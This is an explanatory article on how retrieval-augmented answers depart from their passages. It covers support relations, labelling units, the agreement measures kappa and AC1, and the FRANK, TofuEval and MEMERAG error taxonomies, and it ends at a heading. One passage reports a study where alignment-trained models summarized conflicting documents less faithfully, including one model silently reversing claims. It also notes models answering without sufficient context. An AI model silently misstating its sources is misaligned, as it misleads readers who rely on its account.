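# How language-model answers depart from retrieved passages: the categories annotators use and what they show

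## Retrieved passages, support and annotator agreement

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step first picks passages for a question from a collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's product manuals. A language model then receives the question and those passages, called the retrieved context, and writes an answer from them. The system's operator can update the collection without retraining the model, and readers can check the answer against the passages.

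Such checks often find departures, parts of an answer that the retrieved context does not support. The simplest way to record a departure is with a coarse label, either "supported" or "not supported". Several research groups have also asked annotators, the people who read and label the answers, for a fine label that records how the answer departs. An answer may add a fact, contradict a passage, draw a conclusion that does not follow, or present one person's opinion as settled. What readers can learn from these labels depends on how support is defined, how much text each label covers, and how often independent annotators agree.

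### How a RAG system produces an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever converted every chunk, and each incoming question, into a vector (a list of numbers that stands for its content) and returned the few chunks whose vectors best matched the question's. A generator, the language model BART, then took the question joined to a chunk and produced an answer. One version of the system scored a possible answer like this:

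$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})\approx\sum_{\text{passages}}p(\text{passage}\mid\text{question})\;p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, passage})$$

The retriever supplies the first factor and the generator the second. The generator is not limited to the passage, because BART's parameters, the numerical weights set during training, already encode a good deal of text and influence every word of the output. Without retrieval, BART completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* when given only "The Sun". When no retrieved document contained the answer to a question from one standard set, the full system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that could only copy from the documents would have scored zero.

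Newer systems usually put all the passages in one prompt and instruct the model to use nothing else. *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave each model five Wikipedia passages and asked for an answer based only on them. Models do not always follow this instruction, and they can make errors even when the passages contain all the information they need.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. Even with sufficient contexts, the leading models of 2024 gave wrong answers, usually more often than they declined to answer. Some of these failures came from questions that required combining several facts or doing arithmetic. In others, the benchmark's reference answer did not match the passage, so the error was not clearly the model's. In many cases the researchers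 could not identify a cause. In the tests of *IRB* (2026), every model got some questions wrong even when it already had the right knowledge and the retriever had found the right material, so missing knowledge does not fully explain the errors either.

Training can also make answers less faithful to their source. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models learn in training in one version and conflicted with it in the other. Models that had gone through alignment training, the stage that teaches them to be helpful and avoid harm, summarized the conflicting version less faithfully in every case, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. On safety-related documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time, which a reader can see, while one version of the open model Tulu-3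 70B reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of cases. The conflicting documents were deliberately false and written in an authoritative style, so these rates should not be generalized to ordinary question answering.

When the passages lack the answer, a model should decline to answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 models the same questions twice, once with sufficient context and once with the key information altered or removed. Most models tended to answer rather than decline. Qwen3.6-27B, in its reasoning mode, answered 57% of the questions with insufficient context and declined only 2% of those with sufficient context. Olmo-3-7B tended to decline, answering 12% of the questions with insufficient context and declining 48% of those with sufficient context. Some of the answers given with insufficient context were correct, which the researchers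 attribute to "internal knowledge leakage" from the model's parameters.

An experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found no such leakage. The model was told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, though it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no context and a different instruction. The results may differ partly because Zhang and colleagues' insufficient contexts were close copies of sufficient ones and stayed on topic, so they contained more material that could prompt an answer.

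### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if it is grounded in the retrieved context and factual if it is true in the world. A correct answer drawn from the model's parameters instead of that context is factual but unfaithful, so it still counts as a departure. Cruz Blandón and colleagues asked their annotators to judge whether an answer was grounded in the retrieved context "regardless of your world knowledge".

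An answer can be true even if the retrieved passage doesn't support it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied a similar problem in machine summaries of BBC news articles. One article covered a London mayoral election without giving the year, and a model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, though nothing in the article supported that date. An answer can also be faithful to the passage but false. This would happen if a retrieved web page named Sydney as the capital of Australia and the answer repeated the error.

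Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, argue for holding answers to the passages in settings where the documents are the authoritative record, even if a true addition would help the reader. For example, whether a subscription includes priority email support depends on the plan and may change next month, so what a model learned in training is of little use. Maynez and colleagues were more permissive about summaries and accepted additions that were true and improved the summary. Few of the summaries with added material in their study could be defended this way. Annotators judged only about a tenth of the best system's summaries with material from outside the article to be true, and the share was lower for the other systems.

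### Supported, contradicted or undetermined

The context may support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined, in the terms Belikova and Rykov (2026) use in *Mycelium*. An example from Yu and colleagues contains all three relations. Its context is the rules for a free trial, which lasts 14 days and is open only to new users, who must verify their identity before activation. Eligible users may request one seven-day extension, but only on the free-trial plan. A model's answer makes five claims about these rules.

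| Claim in the answer | Relation to the context |
|---|---|
| The policy covers all users | Contradicted |
| Users need no verification | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension | Supported, by several sentences together |
| The trial includes priority email support | Undetermined |

A claim is therefore supported if it follows from the passages, even when no single sentence contains it. The undetermined claim counts as added information because the rules neither state nor imply anything about email support, though the claim could still be true.

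An older scheme, from Maynez and colleagues, divides departures into "intrinsic" errors, which misuse material from the source, and "extrinsic" content, which does not come from the source. At least 63% of each system's summaries contained extrinsic content and 17 to 20% contained intrinsic errors, as judged unanimously by three annotators. Extrinsic content was even more common in the summaries written by BBC journalists (73%), since journalists add background they know.

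The term "intrinsic" originally covered errors that misused material from the source, even if the source did not contradict them. For example, one summary described Sadiq Khan as a former London mayor. The article mentioned Khan and the office of mayor but did not settle whether he had ever held it, so the error was intrinsic but the claim was undetermined. Later papers simplified the term. In *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), an intrinsic error contradicts the source, as when a summary moves a 2020 earthquake to 2015, and an extrinsic error cannot be verified from the source, as when a summary adds a flood that the source never mentions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) instead defines extrinsic errors as inconsistent with training data or reality, which makes them a matter of factuality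 rather than faithfulness to the source. Figures for "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" errors from different papers may therefore measure different things.

A yes/no verdict drops these distinctions altogether. Suppose that a customer asks about the same free trial and gets one of two answers:

- "The free trial lasts 30 days."
- "The free trial lasts 14 days and includes priority email support."

Both answers are "not supported". The 30-day answer misstates a fact the customer asked for, and anyone who opens the rules can correct it. The answer about email support gets the length right but adds a promise that the rules can neither confirm nor refute, so someone has to consult another document or delete the clause. An engineer would also look for different faults, a misreading in the first case and a tendency to add details in the second. Belikova and Rykov note that a binary label makes contradictions,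 additions, swapped entities and invalid inferences look the same in the data.

### How much text a label covers

Annotators can label the whole answer, a sentence, a claim (a single proposition extracted for checking) or a span (a marked stretch of words). The choice changes the result even when annotators agree about the error. In this answer, only the last clause departs from the rules: "The free trial lasts 14 days. Verified new users can extend it once by seven days, and the trial includes priority email support."

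| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | Not supported |
| Sentence | 1 of 2 supported |
| Claim | 2 of 3 supported |
| Span | 6 of 23 words marked as unsupported |

Verdicts on whole answers penalize length. Yu and colleagues fail an answer if any of its claims is unsupported. If each claim had an independent 95% chance of support, an answer with one claim would pass 95% of the time and an answer with ten claims about 60% of the time. Some schemes reduce this penalty by adding a verdict of partial support.

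Labelling sentences reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the correct clause about the extension fails along with the faulty clause in the same sentence. Labelling claims isolates the fault, but someone has to decide where one claim ends. If an annotator splits the extension into who may have it, whether they need verification, how often they can use it and for how long, the score rises from 2 of 3 to 5 of 6 with no change in the answer. Cruz Blandón and colleagues consider such atomic facts the ideal unit, but note that cost usually leads to labelling sentences or whole documents instead. They also labelled sentences.

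Spans show a reader exactly where to look, but annotators can disagree about where a span starts and ends. One annotator might mark "the trial includes priority email support" and another only "priority email support". In a dataset that keeps each annotator's markings separate, Belikova and Rykov found that 22.3% of the 6,280 pairs of markings that differed were nested in this way, with one annotator's marking inside the other's. They also give an example in which the score for a single detector output ranges from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

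A researcher can use claim labels to work out whether an answer fails, but can't tell which claim was at fault if only the whole answer is labeled as failing.

### Measuring agreement

If two careful annotators often disagree about a label, counts of that label mean little. Raw agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same item the same label. Suppose that *n* annotators each label *N* items with one of *k* labels, and that *n<sub>ij</sub>* of them give item *i* the label *j*. Raw agreement is then

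$$P_o=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{j} n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Annotators who guess will sometimes agree, so researchers usually subtract an estimate of chance agreement, *P<sub>e</sub>*, and rescale:

$$\text{corrected agreement}=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Two common measures share this form and differ only in *P<sub>e</sub>*. Write *p<sub>j</sub>* for the share of all labels that are *j*. Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, and AC1, which Kilem Li Gwet published in 2008, use

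$$P_e^{\text{kappa}}=\sum_{j}p_j^2\qquad\qquad P_e^{\text{AC1}}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j}p_j(1-p_j)$$

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if two annotators drew labels at random in the observed proportions. If nearly every label is "supported", they would nearly always agree by chance, so their observed agreement can exceed chance only slightly. Gwet reasons that annotators guess only on hard items, and that a lopsided set of labels suggests few items are hard.

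In an invented example of the effect, three annotators label two sets of 20 sentences as supported or not supported. Both sets have the same number of disagreements, but most sentences in the first set are supported, while the labels in the second are evenly divided.

| | Mostly supported | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| All three choose "supported" | 16 | 8 |
| All three choose "not supported" | 0 | 8 |
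| Two to one for "supported" | 2 | 2 |
| Two to one for "not supported" | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Chance agreement, kappa | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| **Fleiss' kappa** | **0.26** | **0.73** |
| Chance agreement, AC1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | **0.84** | **0.73** |

In the first set, 54 of the 60 labels are "supported", so kappa's chance term is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.867 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.26. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.867 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.84.

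The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the labels. In the first set, the annotators never agreed unanimously that a sentence was unsupported, and those are the sentences a study of departures is meant to find. Reporting AC1 instead would largely hide this weakness. AC1 can never be lower than kappa on the same labels. Both are 1 when agreement is perfect, and otherwise they are equal only when annotators use every label equally often. A high AC1 with a much lower kappa is a reason to look at how the annotators handled the rare labels.

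Cruz Blandón and colleagues' data show the gap between AC1 and kappa. For the faithfulness of English sentences, AC1 is 0.93 and kappa is 0.77. For the relevance of French sentences to the question, AC1 is 0.93 and kappa is 0.63. These figures come from only 13 English and 23 French sentences. With 13 sentences and three annotators, raw agreement falls by five percentage points if one annotator changes their label for a sentence on which all three had agreed. Maynez and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 to 0.73, but they computed it over single words, so it is not directly comparable with a kappa over sentences.

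Balanced accuracy serves a different purpose: it scores an LLM judge, a language model that labels answers in place of a person, against the human labels. Cruz Blandón and colleagues define it as

$$\text{BAcc}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here *TP* is the number of supported sentences that the judge approves, and *FN* is the number that it rejects. *TN* is the number of unsupported sentences that it rejects, and *FP* is the number that it approves. If 90 of 100 sentences are supported, a judge that approves everything has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss. A judge that approves 72 of the 90 supported sentences and rejects 8 of the 10 unsupported ones scores 80% on both measures, so ordinary accuracy ranks it below the judge that approves everything.

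## TofuEval: where the categories come from

Many of the fine-grained labels for RAG answers come from research on machine-written summaries. A summary can depart from its source document much as an answer can depart from its retrieved context, so the same categories often suit both. Researchers developed the categories first for summaries of news articles, then of short chats, and then of long conversations. Cruz Blandón and colleagues later adapted the scheme for long conversations, TofuEval, to question answering.

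### News articles: which part of the sentence is wrong

Before 2021, most measures of a summary's accuracy gave only a yes/no verdict or a single score. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) took its categories from linguistics to show developers what had gone wrong. In frame semantics, a sentence describes an event through a predicate (roughly, the verb), its main participants and circumstances such as time and place. A summary can get any of these wrong. It can also link statements wrongly or make a statement that nobody can check against the article.

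TofuEval illustrates its categories with a short passage about vaccines. In it, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after a 2014 outbreak. Scientists had sequenced the virus's DNA, identified possible vaccines and then run trials. A COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely in the year the passage was written, although trials have started.

| Category | Faulty summary | Fault |
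|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine | The FDA approved it |
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | It approved the Ebola vaccine |
| Circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | The year was 2019 |
| Coreference | "They say" a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year | Nothing shows who "they" are |
| Discourse link | Scientists run trials, then sequence the DNA | The order is reversed |
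| Out of article | China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials | The passage does not mention China |
| Grammatical | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" | The sentence has no clear meaning |

Three crowd workers judged every sentence of 2,250 summaries, which nine models had written from two collections of news articles. They first decided whether a sentence was accurate and, if not, chose one or more error categories. Agreement on accuracy, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.58 over 4,942 sentences. Agreement on the category was lower, at 0.39, even though that figure covers only sentences that all three workers had judged inaccurate.

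Pagnoni and colleagues argue that thinking in categories nevertheless made the yes/no verdict more objective. On a sample of 20 summaries, the workers' majority verdict agreed with an expert's with a kappa of 0.86, compared with at most 0.74 in earlier work. The workers also went through a tutorial, a qualification test and continuous checks, so the categories may explain only part of the higher agreement.

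The mix of errors depended on the kind of summary. In one collection, where summaries averaged three sentences, entity and coreference errors were the most common. In the other, which had one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the workers mostly found out-of-article content and entity errors. The BBC summaries had no faulty links between sentences because each was only one sentence long.

### Short chats: who did what, and whether it has happened

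A chat gives a summarizer problems that a news article does not. People write "I" and "you", and the summary has to replace these words with the right names. Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *CONFIT*, built a scheme for such dialogues with eight types of error:

- missing information
- redundant information
- wrong circumstances, such as a date or place
- wrong reference, as when Darlene asks Mohit about a test although Mohit asked Darlene
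- wrong negation
- a wrong object, such as a spoon in place of a glass
- wrong tense
- wrong modality, as when "School may be cancelled today" becomes "School is cancelled today"

FRANK had counted modality among the circumstances of an event. Tense and modality got categories of their own for chats, where people make and change plans. In one example, Amanda writes that she has just texted Larry, but in the summary she is going to text him.

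Wrong references were the main problem apart from omissions. Across 100 chats, they appeared in 25% to 46% of the summaries by three standard models of the time, while tense errors appeared in 2% or 3%. The same models put wrong objects in 2% to 10% of their chat summaries but in 45% to 55% of their summaries of workplace meetings, which have far more turns than the chats. Only 20 meetings were included, so one summary changes a model's rate by five percentage points, but the gap is too large to come from one or two unusual meetings.

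*Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) points out two weaknesses in the scheme. The scheme's definitions compare the model's summary with a human-written reference summary, which cannot represent the whole dialogue and may contain mistakes. The scheme also treats missing and redundant information as factual errors, although a summary can omit something and still be accurate. The annotators had the full dialogue, so their labels may be better than the definitions suggest. The objection about omissions matters more, because missing information was the most common error type, appearing in 55% to 63% of the three models' chat summaries.

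### Long conversations: inference and opinion

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) extended the chat scheme to interviews and city council meetings. (The lead author, Liyan Tang, is not the Xiangru Tang who led the work on chats.) *TofuEval*'s conversations average about 950 words, compared with 130 in an earlier benchmark of chat summaries, and typically have about five speakers.

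Length and the number of speakers create new ways to go wrong. The facts for one sentence of a summary may come from several turns, so the model has to combine them, and it can combine them badly. Speakers also mix facts with opinions, and a short summary easily loses track of whose opinion it was. Liyan Tang and colleagues therefore added reasoning errors and opinions stated as fact. They judged summaries against the conversation itself and moved omissions to a separate score for completeness. The resulting scheme has seven types, with these published examples:

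| Type | What the summary sentence does | Example | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic information | Adds content that the source does not contain and cannot verify | President Obama has called for reforms in procurement | It does not explicitly mention such a call by Obama |
| Mis-referencing | Attaches a property or event from the source to the wrong entity | The current fleet is over budget and overdue | The planned replacement is over budget and overdue |
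| Opinion as fact | Presents someone's opinion as a fact | Airlines have forfeited the right to self-regulate | A travel expert holds this opinion |
| Reasoning error | Draws a wrong inference from evidence in the source | Three carmakers plan to cut 300,000 jobs in total | 30,000 + 30,000 + 40,000 = 100,000 |
| Tense/modality error | Changes when, or how certainly, something happens | A judge has allowed students who did not pass to potentially graduate | The ruling could allow them to graduate |
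| Contradiction | Fully contradicts the source by adding or dropping a negation, or by using an opposite | Experts disagree that weather is beyond airlines' control | The expert accepts that weather is beyond their control |
| Nuanced meaning shift | Paraphrases with words that have a different sense | A trial is set to "begin" on Monday | It is set to "resume" |

"Contradiction" is much narrower in TofuEval than in the three-way division into supported, contradicted and undetermined claims. If the source says the carmakers plan to cut 100,000 jobs, a summary that says 300,000 conflicts with it, yet TofuEval classes this as a reasoning error. A summary that says a trial begins on Monday also conflicts with a source that says it resumes that day, but TofuEval doesn't count this as a contradiction. A low count of contradictions in TofuEval therefore doesn't mean that few summaries conflict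 with their source. Some errors also don't clearly fit any of the definitions. A wrong year had its own category in both earlier schemes, but it is neither a negation nor an opposite, and it is not a reasoning error unless the model miscalculated it. The annotators could choose "other", but no sentences ended up in that category.

The distinctions between acceptable sentences and errors can be fine. In one of the published conversations, a CNN interview, the travel expert Terry Trippler predicts what a government report on airline service will find. One summary stated that the report "will show airlines haven't fully delivered on service promises", and an annotator marked this as an opinion stated as fact. Another stated that the airlines had promised improvements "but have not fully delivered", and this passed. The difference is defensible because the interviewer also describes the service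 as less than perfect despite the promises, while only Trippler predicts the report's findings. Still, an annotator reading quickly could have treated the two sentences alike.

The same summaries mention complaints about "inaccurate fare quotes". In the interview, Trippler described passengers who said airlines did not tell them about cheaper internet fares. The label was "nuanced meaning shift", but "extrinsic information" would also have been reasonable, because nobody in the interview complains about a wrong quote.

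### Common knowledge and outside evidence

In TofuEval, annotators do not count an addition as an error if it is "everyday commonsense knowledge". For example, if a council votes to close its libraries on December 25, the summary can mention Christmas even if the meeting transcript never uses the word.

The definition exempts what everyone knows but gives no test for deciding what that includes. The date of a particular mayoral election, as in Maynez and colleagues' example, probably isn't exempt. A less clear case is an answer about a free trial that adds that customers must enter a credit card. Some annotators might accept this as the usual practice, although the company's rules may differ. The exemption saves annotators from marking trivial additions, but it makes some of their verdicts depend on what they find obvious.

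Under a separate rule, an inference counts as a reasoning error, rather than extrinsic information, only if its evidence is in the source. Suppose the conversation about the carmakers had given the cuts at General Motors and Ford but not the 40,000 at DaimlerChrysler, and the model had added that number from its training. The total of 100,000 would still be correct, but the sentence would count as extrinsic information.

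This rule makes reasoning errors more informative for a developer, since each one shows a model mishandling evidence it had. It also makes extrinsic information a broad category, covering both invented facts and sensible inferences from outside knowledge.

### How the linguists labelled the summaries

The dataset has 100 conversations, half of them NPR and CNN interviews and half city council meetings. A language model proposed three topics for each conversation, and five models then wrote a summary of each topic, with instructions to stay under 50 words. After removing outputs that were not summaries, the researchers had 1,479 summaries with 3,966 sentences. Professional linguistic annotators judged each summary sentence by sentence. They passed a sentence if the conversation stated or implied it, and wrote a short explanation for each one that failed.

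Two annotators independently labeled a subset. Their agreement on whether a sentence passed was only fair to moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the council meetings. Their explanations showed that agreement was low because annotators often failed a sentence when the summary was incomplete or off topic, neither of which makes a sentence unfaithful. The researchers then reviewed the explanations, without seeing which model had written each summary, and removed these false alarms. The review could not recover errors that the annotators had missed, and TofuEval gives no agreement figure for the corrected labels.

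*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) suggests that problems remained. It looked for ambiguous and mistaken labels in several datasets, including 100 items from each half of TofuEval. It classed 13 interview items and 11 council items as ambiguous, and at least six others in each half changed to the opposite verdict.

In a separate step, linguists among the authors read the explanations and assigned each failed sentence one or more of the seven types. They opened the conversation only when an explanation left the type unclear. After four practice rounds, their Fleiss' kappa reached 0.78. This is twice FRANK's 0.39 for categories, but FRANK's crowd workers had to find the fault themselves, whereas TofuEval's linguists usually had an explanation that already described it. An explanation such as "It is the opinion of Trippler, and not a fact" makes the type easy to choose.

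The agreement score of 0.78 therefore shows that trained people can sort written explanations consistently, but not that they would choose the same error type from the conversation alone. There is some indirect evidence that they might, because when two annotators marked the same sentence as containing an error, their explanations had the same meaning more than 95% of the time. This suggests that TofuEval's annotators disagreed mostly about whether a sentence contained an error, and much less about what the error was.

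Annotators marked only errors within a single sentence, because the task was already complex. This leaves out faulty links between sentences, which FRANK records. For example, two accurate sentences can together give the wrong impression of which event came first. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for dialogue summaries, has a category for summaries that present the turns of a conversation in the wrong order.

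### Error rates on main and marginal topics

Annotators also labeled each topic as main or marginal. About three-quarters were main topics, central to the conversation. The speakers mentioned the rest only briefly or, in a few cases, hardly at all. Every model made more errors on marginal topics.

| Sentences with an error (%) | Interviews, main | Interviews, marginal | Council, main | Council, marginal |
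|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 17.6 | 36.8 |
| WizardLM-7B | 29.1 | 36.4 | 21.3 | 42.4 |
| WizardLM-13B | 17.4 | 27.2 | 15.8 | 25.4 |
| WizardLM-30B | 14.6 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8 | 13.6 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| **Average** | **17.5** | **27.8** | **14.4** | **27.8** |

A summary fails if any of its sentences fails, so failure rates are higher for whole summaries than for single sentences. On average, 37.2% of interview summaries on main topics failed, as did 46.0% of those on marginal topics. For council meetings, the figures were 30.4% and 43.6%. The researchers chose their models in early June 2023, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models err.

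The error types help to explain the gap, because extrinsic information rose sharply on marginal topics. Liyan Tang and colleagues found that when a conversation barely touched on a topic, models made informed guesses from background knowledge. Under the rule about outside evidence, even sensible guesses count as extrinsic information. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that most models in RAG systems still tend to answer when the retrieved passages lack the answer.

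GPT-3.5-Turbo added far less extrinsic information than the other models on marginal topics. It often wrote about something else in the conversation instead, and occasionally it stated that the conversation did not discuss the topic. A sentence about the wrong topic still counts as faithful if it is accurate, and TofuEval scored relevance only for main topics. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low error rate on marginal topics therefore doesn't reflect that some of its summaries would not have helped the reader.

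The error rates also weight every error equally. Overstating job cuts by 200,000 counts as much as writing "begin" for "resume", and either is enough to fail a summary. A model with a few serious errors can therefore score better than a model with many trivial ones.

### Which types automatic detectors missed

Liyan Tang and colleagues also tested programs that try to find unsupported sentences. Some were LLM judges, including GPT-4. Others were smaller specialized detectors, such as AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports a sentence and flags the sentence if the score is below a threshold. For each type of error, the researchers measured recall, the share of sentences with that error that a program flagged.

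All the detectors in this comparison did fairly well on extrinsic information, although GPT-3.5-Turbo caught only about half of it. TofuEval suggests that unfamiliar names and events make such additions easy to spot. On the other six types, the specialized detectors had much higher recall than the LLM judges.

High recall can simply mean that a detector flags a lot of sentences. For the main topics of the interviews, the overall results were:

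| Detector | Errors missed (%) | Correct sentences flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV (specialized) | 17.8 | 47.2 | 67.6 |
| AlignScore (specialized) | 37.9 | 23.9 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 | 68.8 | 1.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.0 | 3.7 | 61.6 |

SummaC-CV flagged almost half of the correct sentences, so it would have caught many errors of any type even if it were poor at telling errors from correct sentences. GPT-4 almost never flagged a correct sentence but missed two-thirds of the errors. In most of the other settings, GPT-4 had the best balanced accuracy despite its lower recall. Recall by type is therefore better for finding the error types a particular detector misses than for ranking detectors.

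The error categories also offer a possible explanation for a result that yes/no labels would leave puzzling. GPT-4's balanced accuracy on council sentences was 90.3% for marginal topics but only 67.5% for main topics, where the models had made fewer errors. TofuEval hypothesizes that errors on main topics include less extrinsic information, so a larger share are types that detectors tend to miss. A detector's score may thus depend heavily on the mix of errors in its test set.

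He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found a similar pattern when they tested four methods that estimate how unreliable a summary is from the model's outputs alone, for example by comparing several outputs for the same request. Extrinsic information was the only one of the seven types on which all four methods beat a random ranking. The method with the best average did well on opinions stated as fact but did worse than random on contradictions. The test used only 100 dialogue-summary pairs, so the results for some types may rest on few examples.

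## MEMERAG: the categories applied to question answering

MEMERAG applies TofuEval's categories, which were used for summaries, to the answers of a RAG system. Cruz Blandón and colleagues built the dataset mainly so that developers could test LLM judges against human labels. Native speakers labelled every sentence of 1,250 answers and recorded what was wrong with each unsupported one, so the dataset also shows how answers to ordinary questions depart from Wikipedia passages in five languages. The annotators agreed much less on the type of a departure than on whether there was one.

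### Questions, passages and answers

MEMERAG takes its English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi questions from MIRACL, an earlier dataset for testing search in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote MIRACL's questions, and annotators marked which Wikipedia passages were relevant to each one. Cruz Blandón and colleagues wanted native questions because translated text tends to have simpler grammar and vocabulary than what people write in their own language.

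MEMERAG first removed questions whose answers change over time, such as "How old is Drake Hogestyn?", because passages from different years could conflict. MIRACL has about ten passages per question, and to reduce the annotators' work, the researchers kept the five ranked highest by BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. If none of the five was relevant, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked one with the best-ranked relevant passage. Every context therefore has at least one relevant passage, so the results provide little evidence about answers given when a search finds nothing relevant.

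Five models wrote the answers: Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers dropped any question that one of the models answered in fewer than ten words, which skews the sample towards questions that call for explanation. They then drew 250 of the remaining questions per language, 50 for each model. The answers contain 2,322 sentences.

Professional annotators labelled each sentence of the answers for faithfulness and for relevance to the question. The English annotation took about 25 hours, or 5.5 minutes per question. To help the annotators agree, MEMERAG used Llama 3 70B to highlight the sentences in the passages that might support the answer. If the model failed to highlight some evidence, the annotators could all overlook it too.

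In each language, three annotators labelled 10 of the 250 questions, and only one annotator labelled each of the other 240.

### The labels in a worked example

The three coarse labels are "supported", "not supported" and "challenging to determine". Ten fine labels explain the first two. Three describe kinds of support, and seven describe departures. The departures are TofuEval's error types, except tense and modality errors, plus "other mistake" for problems the summarization scheme does not cover.

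An invented example can illustrate all of them. Suppose that someone asks what trials of two migraine drugs, Lumerol and Tavazine, have found, and the system retrieves these passages:

> A 2019 trial gave Lumerol to 240 adults who had up to six migraines a month. After 12 weeks, 96 of them had at most half as many attacks as before. No patients dropped out. The results suggest that Lumerol may prevent migraines in adults.

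> A 2021 trial gave Tavazine to 180 adults who had at least 15 migraines a month. After 12 weeks, 54 of them had at most half as many attacks as before. "Tavazine is not worth its price," said Ana Reis, a neurologist who did not take part in the trial.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) includes a prompt for LLM judges that turns MEMERAG's categories into a list of conditions. The tests for the six named departures in the table follow that prompt.

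| Label | Sentence in the answer | Test and result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct paraphrase | The Lumerol trial had 240 adult patients. | Does a passage state this in other words? The first one does. |
| Logical conclusion | Attacks fell by at least half in 40% of the patients on Lumerol. | Does it follow from the passages? Yes, because 96 / 240 = 40%. |
| Other support | Here are the results of the two trials. | Is it acceptable without restating or inferring a fact? Arguably, since it only introduces the results. |
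| Added information | Lumerol caused nausea in some patients. | Is it missing from the passages and impossible to infer? Yes, they do not mention side effects. |
| Contradiction | Some patients dropped out of the Lumerol trial. | Does it conflict with the passages? Yes, nobody dropped out. |
| Mis-referencing | The Tavazine trial had 240 patients. | Does it attach information from the passages to the wrong thing? Yes, the Lumerol trial had 240. |
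| Nuance shift | Lumerol prevents migraines in adults. | Does it change the certainty, specificity or nuance? Yes, the passage has "may prevent". |
| Opinion as fact | Tavazine is not worth its price. | Does it present an opinion as a fact? Yes, this is Reis's view. |
| Wrong reasoning | Lumerol works better than Tavazine. | Does it draw a conclusion that the passages do not allow? Yes, the two groups of patients were too different to compare. |
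| Other mistake | Tavazine 180 the attacks adults. | Is it faulty in a way that no other label covers? Yes, it has no clear meaning. |
| Challenging to determine | The two trials had similar results. | Can the annotator settle it? Not easily, because 40% and 30% may or may not count as similar. |

Small changes in wording can change a sentence's category. "A larger share of patients improved on Lumerol than on Tavazine" is a logical conclusion from the two percentages. "Lumerol works better" is based on the same evidence but doesn't account for the Tavazine patients having far more migraines to begin with.

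Some sentences also fit more than one category. The claim that the Tavazine trial had 240 patients attaches a number to the wrong trial, but it also contradicts the second passage, which gives 180. TofuEval's linguists could record both errors, but MEMERAG has only one fine-grained label per sentence, so two annotators who both understand the mistake can still choose different labels.

A wrong date or duration had no clear category in TofuEval, but it would count as a contradiction under the prompt by Liu and colleagues. Their test for contradictions also covers inaccurate paraphrases, so it would include a claim that the Lumerol trial lasted 20 weeks.

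The examples published by Cruz Blandón and colleagues include two unusual sentences. One Hindi answer stated that the passages mentioned no gas for treating cancer, and the annotator marked it as a logical conclusion. A claim that something is absent can therefore be supported even if no passage states it. A German answer to a question about universities in Pennsylvania included the sentence "Here are some examples:", which the annotator marked as a contradiction and as unrelated to the question. "Contradiction" is a surprising choice because the sentence on its own makes no claim about universities. If annotators often treated such introductory phrases this way, some of the contradictions in the dataset are not factual conflicts.

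### From the pilot to the flow chart

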